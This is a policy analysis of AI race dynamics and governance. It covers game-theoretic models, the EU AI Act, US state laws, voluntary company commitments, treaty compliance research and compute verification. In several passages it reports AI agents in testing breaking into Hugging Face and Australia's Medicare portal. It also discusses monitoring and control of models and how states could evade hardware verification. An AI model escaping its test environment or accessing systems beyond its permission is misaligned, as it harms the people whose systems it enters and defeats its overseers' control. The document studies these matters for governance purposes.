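Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the competitors. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the probability of avoiding disaster. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the laggard holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e. The danger is therefore greatest when enmity is high and the lead is small. With total enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that safety level.

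*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption about disaster by allowing an uncontrolled system to be worse for a state than losing to a rival. In its model, two states either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. When states fear disaster less than a rival's lead, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. When they fear disaster more, the situation can become a game of trust, and when they fear it enough, both pause out of self-interest. The front-runner may also pause while the laggard takes the chance to race, an outcome that a symmetrical table can't show.

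The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe for racing states at 15%, based on surveys of researchers, who may have no good way of estimating it.

Other modellers are more pessimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore always becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe would be.

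The original table can show how this might happen. Subtracting 1.5 from both states' payoffs whenever either of them races represents a disaster that would hit both. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, so A no longer wants to race against a restrained rival. But if the rival is already racing, A gets 0.5 by joining in and −0.5 by holding back. The gap is still 1, and it would still be 1 if the disaster were a hundred times worse, because A suffers it either way. Fear of a shared disaster can stop a state from starting a race, but it gives the state no reason to leave one unless a second racer adds enough to the danger. Two developers in a hurry probably do make more dangerous mistakes than one, but nobody knows how many more.

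A single race can also change from one game to the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology earns more as it advances but may also ruin them both. The players could also be states. Each company weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of ruin. If another year of development would raise its profits by 5% and carries a 3% chance of ruin, it continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can perfectly observe what the other is doing, both stop by that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will notice and follow.

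Fudenberg and Koh find that racing for ever can become self-sustaining when detection is slow, and that it is the only equilibrium when trust is low. Faster detection can backfire at middling levels of trust, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. These results support monitoring, but in the model, stopping is permanent. A government can restart a training programme it has halted, so real monitoring would have to continue indefinitely.

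There may also be no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option earn more than two who always choose the safe one (68 against 59 in total), as long as nothing goes wrong. The safe players earn more only if the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Someone who thinks the real risk is far below that level will conclude that both states should race, and no treaty design will persuade them otherwise.

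Some developers talk as if they were in an assurance game. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Such statements commit them to nothing. The Trump administration's talk of winning a race fits the prisoner's dilemma better, at least for now. Since the two games call for different remedies, a sensible agreement would include both penalties and ways of building confidence.

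### Would two national laws do?

The game has only two players, the United States and China, and strict laws in both would cover nearly all frontier development without a treaty. This objection to the first premise doesn't explain why either government would pass such a law, since in the prisoner's dilemma each does better without one. A legislature could address this by making its limits apply only while the other country has equivalent ones. Two such laws would in effect be an agreement, and the problem of detection would return because each government would still need to know whether the other was enforcing its law.

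The objection is stronger for rules that don't slow a developer down much. Protecting a model from theft helps the host state in the race, because the most likely thief may be its rival. Reporting incidents to a regulator takes some staff time. A government has domestic reasons to require both, whatever happens abroad, so the first premise is false for these rules. The premise is more plausible for rules that would delay a training run or keep a profitable model off the market, because a government that acts alone bears most of the burden while foreigners get much of the benefit.

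### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers, including the leading American and Chinese ones, if they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Nemko Digital's summary, providers of models with systemic risk must also test and evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack.

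These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The EU's amending law of 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the company thought it had a one in four chance of being caught, it would expect to lose at most €300 million, and a few months' lead over a competitor could be worth more than that.

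The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These requests are not findings that anyone broke the law. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright, and that Chinese firms were among them.

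*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about their agents' break-ins, after the AI Office judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026), the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

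It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the lawyers Constantin cites think this exemption includes the break-ins. A Commission official told reporters that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico says the companies may challenge this reading in court. Even if the Commission wins, the rules would apply only after a model escapes, and the public would have wanted somebody to check the test environment before then.

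The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, European civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The host state can also block a foreign regulator's access to a model. Before August, a Commission spokesperson promised that the new powers would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed, according to IAPP. But if the United States repeated its June order and barred foreigners from a model, Anthropic could not obey both governments. The Commission could then fine the company or ban the model from Europe, but neither measure would let the Commission's experts examine it.

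### Frontier laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

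OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state has some of the leverage of a host country. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That may be more than the EU can require for an unreleased model.

The penalties are much weaker than Europe's. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties and a negligible share for the largest. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts as its own category of incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, would not qualify under that category. These laws make developers disclose more, but they don't require them to get permission to train or release a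 model, and Congress could override them.

### How far the Brussels effect goes

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set standards for the world without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making a separate version for everyone else would be expensive, it follows them everywhere. Bradford argues that this happens when the EU has a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, a target that cannot move away and a product that is hard to split into regional versions. If the same is true of AI, competition between jurisdictions could raise standards, and a race to the bottom would be less of a worry.

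Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so testing it for dangerous capabilities or protecting it from theft to satisfy the EU also covers customers in Brazil. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But a developer can easily vary a product's filters, features and launch dates by country. California and New York require safety frameworks similar to those the EU code calls for, but this is weak evidence of copying, because several developers had published such frameworks before any of these rules applied.

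Relocation threatens the AI Act less than it threatens a host state's law. A company can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because the duties apply to any company that sells in Europe. It could in principle escape an American limit on training by training somewhere else, though data centres and power supplies are slow to move, and the US government can restrict exports of the chips needed.

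Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. The developer of a systemic-risk model keeps its legal duties even if it releases the model under an open licence (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Commission can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, and it may be unable to collect a fine from a foreign company with no business in Europe.

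Developers can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Meta objected mainly to data protection rules, but developers can avoid the AI Act in the same way. They would lose European revenue by withholding a finished product, so most will probably do so rarely. A model that a developer keeps for its own research earns no European revenue, so this deterrent does not apply, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Virkkunen herself is seeking a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN because she says such incidents are often international and likely to recur.

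## Voluntary, binding and enforceable commitments

The wider agreement that Virkkunen wants could be a treaty, a joint statement by leaders or company promises that governments endorse. Governments and developers have tried versions of all three for AI, and states have a long record of treaties on other subjects. That record is the best evidence on whether commitments hold once they become hard to keep.

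### Obligation, precision and delegation

A promise can be legally binding and still be weak. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, therefore grade commitments on three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule binds its parties in law, so that they cannot drop it when their preferences change.
- Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids.
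- Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

An American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three dimensions, because it binds polluters, sets a numerical limit and leaves agencies and courts to apply it. Other commitments are high on one dimension and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding.

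The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives no court or inspectorate the authority to decide whether a government has broken it. A party can also withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and nobody can overrule that judgement. Most arms control agreements repeat this clause. If an AI treaty included it, a government that thought it was losing the race could withdraw just when its restraint mattered most.

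A binding treaty still allows a state that suffers from a breach to demand reparation or withhold equivalent benefits, and it requires the accused government to argue from the treaty's text rather than from its own interests. If a government ignores a political declaration, others can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this makes much practical difference when delegation is weak, but they note that governments choose very carefully which kind of document to sign, which suggests that governments think the choice matters.

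Delegation to a third party is only a rough guide to enforceability. A court may rule against a state that nobody is willing to punish. The United States and the Soviet Union had no court for their arms treaties, but each could watch the other and resume building weapons if the other cheated. As in the game between two host states, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, and a third party is one of several ways to raise either.

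Precise rules for frontier AI, such as a threshold of computing operations, go out of date. Domestic law often deals with this problem by combining a vague standard with a strong interpreter. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to work out what that means. Abbott and colleagues consider this combination almost as strong as precise law backed by a court. Without such an interpreter, the people a vague standard is meant to limit usually end up interpreting it.

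### Four AI commitments compared

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports, study risks to society and work on social problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the wording as often vague. In one passage, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without specifying how much power is enough.

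Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Unusually for a company pledge, the signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so a company may be able to raise a threshold and release a riskier model without breaking its promise.

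The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only treaty of the four. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It therefore needs at least four more, and three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified. China has not signed.

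If the convention enters into force, it will bind governments, which have considerable freedom to decide how it applies to private companies. Norway declared it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU said it would do so mainly through its existing AI Act. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures", so a developer in a country that followed its example might notice little change.

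Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive their reports. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This promise applies to training as well as release, so it covers some accidents that the EU's rules may miss.

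The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing of their models, whereas the new auditors are supposed to examine whether a company's own controls work. But the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord, without naming any. On 3 December the signatories agreed on a timetable, but it does not define what counts as a robust control.

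The ratings below apply the three dimensions to all four commitments. They are rough, and Abbott and colleagues warn against reading even their own table as a strict ranking.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | Low | Low | The company itself |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low | Moderate on publishing, low on thresholds | Low | The company itself |
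| Council of Europe convention, 2024 (not in force on 23 October 2026) | High, once in force | Low | Low | The parties, at home and in joint meetings |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low | Low | Low | Company staff, its chosen auditor and its board |

The convention has a similar profile to the Council of Europe's older convention on national minorities, which Abbott and colleagues rate high on obligation and low on the other two dimensions. No row in the table combines a legal duty with an outside body empowered to apply it.

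This section leaves out one voluntary arrangement because its terms are secret. The federal government reviews frontier systems under an unpublished framework, and companies take part voluntarily under the executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Without access to it, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept its promises.

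Governments often have reasons to choose softer commitments. Abbott and colleagues observe that these suit subjects on which states disagree about the norms and guard their sovereignty, which fairly describes AI. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that both states and firms often prefer less precise or less binding arrangements because these have advantages of their own. Soft commitments can also harden. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed few specific duties, and two years later governments added the much more precise Montreal Protocol. The accord's signatories likewise allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

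Legal force does not guarantee that a rule will last. President Trump revoked Biden's requirement to share safety test results, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments of 2023.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the 2023 commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, which they applied to all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

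The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed a year after the first group. The average is a poor measure of frontier developers because it includes companies such as Salesforce and Palantir. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

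Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure is compatible with the company scores they report, which average at most about 21%. Some of the zeros matter little, since several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta's zero is harder to excuse this way, although Meta released many of its weights deliberately.

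The companies tended to keep promises that suited their business. All 16 published information on what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. One exception to this pattern is that none of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although doing so would have cost little.

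A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reasons to keep their defences against theft secret. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no baseline, so its results do not distinguish what companies did because of the commitments from what they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the promises better.

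The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had published one, at a time when 20 had signed. This count does not measure whether companies follow their frameworks, and nobody has scored the Seoul promises in as much detail as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier ones.

These figures cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether promises weaken as competition grows. Anthropic's record is more informative. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, previously included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked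 a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasoning can be inferred from the game between two host states, in which the player that restrains itself alone gets the worst result. A cautious developer might also argue that the world is no safer if it stops and a less cautious one takes its place. But every developer can make this argument, and a pledge that lapses when a rival is close provides no restraint when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic announced the change openly, so nobody can accuse it of deceit. The episode is the clearest evidence that a costly voluntary promise can fail under competitive pressure, although it is only one decision by one company.

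OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach supports the same conclusion. Görgen cites a New York Times report that employees had warned management months earlier that new models were inadequately monitored during testing. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Voluntary reporting also worked badly afterwards. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it left the case off its published list of incidents.

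### The case for company-led coordination

Some developers accept that a company cannot hold back alone for long, and want companies to do it together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed support by writing "Dario is right", but did not commit xAI to anything.

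Hassabis has proposed an industry self-regulator. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have been meeting since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. Görgen reports that Altman told employees the companies would have to do this themselves, without the government.

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. A few companies can agree on a testing method and change it within weeks, while a treaty may wait years for ratification. Company engineers know where controls fail, and an internal evaluator can see a model long before a regulator who has to wait for its release. Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary commitments but grant that they let companies try different methods and can work across countries with different legal systems. If developers are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back as long as the others did, seeing inside each other's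 companies might be enough to get them to hold back.

Embedded evaluators improve the chance of detecting a breach, but the pledges include no penalties. A company can also end an evaluator's access unless a contract or law prevents it. Even with an agreement on pace, American companies would fear Chinese developers, who are not part of these arrangements. The companies may also need a government's permission to slow down, because antitrust law generally forbids rivals to limit output together.

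Görgen objects that the companies that failed to contain their own agents have won authority over the rules, while most of the world is absent from the meetings. He is a hostile critic, but the Medicare case makes it hard to trust OpenAI with designing the rules on incident reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government could keep the speed of company-led testing and reduce the conflict of interest by requiring auditors to report serious failures to a public authority.

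### Whether treaties do better

Like voluntary pledges, most treaties have a disappointing record, though the weakness of pledges is often used to argue for a treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on what treaties achieve. Steven Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

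The treaties concerned the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research* reports that Hoffman and colleagues also compared treaty mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and found that only enforcement was associated with greater effectiveness.

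This research supports the premise that AI commitments must be enforceable, with some reservations. Governments may be more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already mean to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. The research also covers only treaties that have been evaluated quantitatively, and this is difficult to do for a treaty that prevents a rare disaster. Hoffman and colleagues also conclude that successful treaties work more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes. So penalties seem to help, but probably not through years of litigation between governments.

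The result for transparency should worry supporters of a modest AI agreement. Governments might most easily agree on incident reporting and published safety frameworks, and both rely on disclosure to change behaviour. The failure to find an effect in other fields gives little reason to expect much from disclosure alone, though it does not prove that disclosure is useless for AI.

### Easy promises and demanding ones

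Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments generally intend to keep their agreements. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or social and economic conditions have changed. Punishment is a poor remedy for any of these problems. A government that lacks trained inspectors needs money and advice, and one that has misread a clause needs a way to settle its meaning.

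Chayes and Chayes also distrust sanctions on practical grounds. Only major powers can impose them alone, usually on weaker states, and retaliation may destroy cooperation that everyone will need later. They trust transparency more, because governments expect to gain less from cheating when they expect to be caught.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that it means much, because governments choose which treaties to sign and mostly avoid those they expect somebody to break. They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member who counts wrong notes may find that orchestras that rehearse less play just as accurately, and conclude that rehearsals waste money. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

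Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. To show why deep treaties need penalties, they give the example of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The larger the agreed cut, the faster the gain from cheating rises. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but the argument holds more generally. A deeper agreement creates a stronger temptation to cheat and so needs a heavier penalty.

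Their examples mostly fit the claim that deeper agreements have stronger enforcement. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required little and would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Trade rules became deeper, and governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old trade agreement, the accused country could veto a ruling against itself, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When they created the World Trade Organization, they made that authorisation nearly automatic. Across a set of multilateral environmental agreements, depth and enforcement have a correlation of 0.74.

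The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had depth but no effective penalties. It limited the size of warships, and several navies cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Ambiguity and incapacity do not convincingly explain these violations, because shipbuilders know how much their ships weigh.

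Chayes and Chayes's explanations also fit poorly with the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 European agreement on air pollution. The text was clear, the parties had enough time, and states with greater political capacity did not comply better. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are a challenge to Downs and colleagues, because they made deep cuts without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they appear to have. That is plausible, but it also shows a weakness in their argument. Because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, it is easy to call any successful agreement shallow after the fact.

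Both sides are probably right about different promises. Help with definitions and staff may achieve more than penalties when a host state has its own reasons to adopt a rule, such as incident reporting. Delaying a training run that a rival could finish first is a deep commitment, and there is little evidence that governments or companies would honour it without penalties. The White House scores and Anthropic's abandoned pledge fit this division fairly well. By the same reasoning, if the signatories of the September accord all complete their audits on time, that may only mean that the audits were easy.

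Incapacity means something different for AI than it did for Chayes and Chayes. They had in mind a poor country that cannot afford enough pollution inspectors, and it makes sense to be patient with such a country while it hires them. OpenAI and its competitors have plenty of money but may not yet know how to guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. A company could sign the accord in good faith, try hard and still break its promise about hacking. Fining it afterwards would not give it the technique it lacked. A regulator that could refuse a licence could make the company demonstrate control first, but none of the four commitments gives anyone that power.

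## Checking compliance and punishing breach

A licence restrains a developer only if somebody can discover unlicensed training and make it costly. An agreement between states needs several parts to do this:

1. A regulated quantity, such as the computing power that goes into training a model, the model's abilities in tests, or its release to customers.
2. A threshold above which the rule applies.
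3. Declarations, in which each state reports the chips and training runs above the threshold.
4. Checks on whether the declarations are true and complete.
5. A body that rules on whether a state has broken the agreement.
6. A penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

Researchers have mostly studied how to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification measures in eight proposals but does not analyse what happens after a violation is detected.

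### What to count, and where to draw the line

Release to customers is the easiest of the three quantities to observe, but the break-ins of 2026 showed that a rule on release can take effect too late. Tested capability is the closest measure of the danger, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a capability limit takes effect only once the model exists.

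Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows it in advance, and outsiders can try to count the thousands of specialised chips that large runs need. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) settle for limiting compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they would prefer to limit capability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. ICT4Peace (2026) would apply binding rules only to systems above a threshold that combines compute and capability. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system.

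Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap the size of training runs. The caps range from 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's proposal, to 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table scales up that estimate and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's view of how easily outsiders could find a facility that its owner had not tried to hide.

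| Undeclared facility, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | With difficulty |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes |

The large facilities would take longer than these times, which are calculated as if 100,000 chips worked together as efficiently as 16. Even so, how hard the agreement is to police depends largely on the ceiling. A violator would need a very large facility to reach 10²⁷ in a reasonable time, and satellites can probably find it, but a facility that satellites may well miss could pass 10²⁴ in under two weeks. The lower ceiling therefore requires much more intrusive checking, though it leaves a wider margin of safety.

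### Methods of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that chips did what their owner declared and that nobody is using undeclared chips, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one.

A chip registry helps most with the second job. Starting one for new chips is fairly easy because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's emerging domestic supply chain is the main complication.

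Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it located facilities for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred facilities of 10,000 chips each.

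Satellites can close part of this gap. In one open study, a classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed every smaller one. This is only one study, its sample had few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tries to conceal a facility, nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

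Inspecting known data centres is the most mature way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. There is plenty of precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. An inspector can count chips and read serial numbers, but can't tell by looking at a chip what it is computing.

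Inspectors could use monitoring hardware to answer that question. Security features inside a chip could record traces of the work it does, which would give the clearest view. But a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American-designed chip's records of an American company's work. Devices outside the chip, such as power meters or taps on network cables, partly avoid this problem, and inspectors could add some types to existing data centres.

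*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such system. The inspecting side captures all traffic between the data centre and the outside world, then computes and timestamps a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of it. If inspectors later ask, the owner has to show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. This provides evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors must still check separately whether the work was allowed. The method also can't be used on data centres they don't know about.

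Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until substantial further research is done. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state.

Governments can already use methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using their intelligence services. Nobody knows how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about a secret breach and how loyal they are. Other countries also can't easily check intelligence, so an accused government can claim the evidence was invented.

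Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They conclude that each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but many of the technologies do not exist yet. Their working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews.

If two independent methods each catch half of all breaches, together they catch three-quarters, and the penalty needed for deterrence is a third lower than with one method alone. The gain is smaller if the methods tend to miss the same breaches. For example, a secret project that chose only loyal staff would probably evade both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

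### A ceiling on training, or a body that convenes states

Draft treaties go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's far more detailed draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data beforehand.

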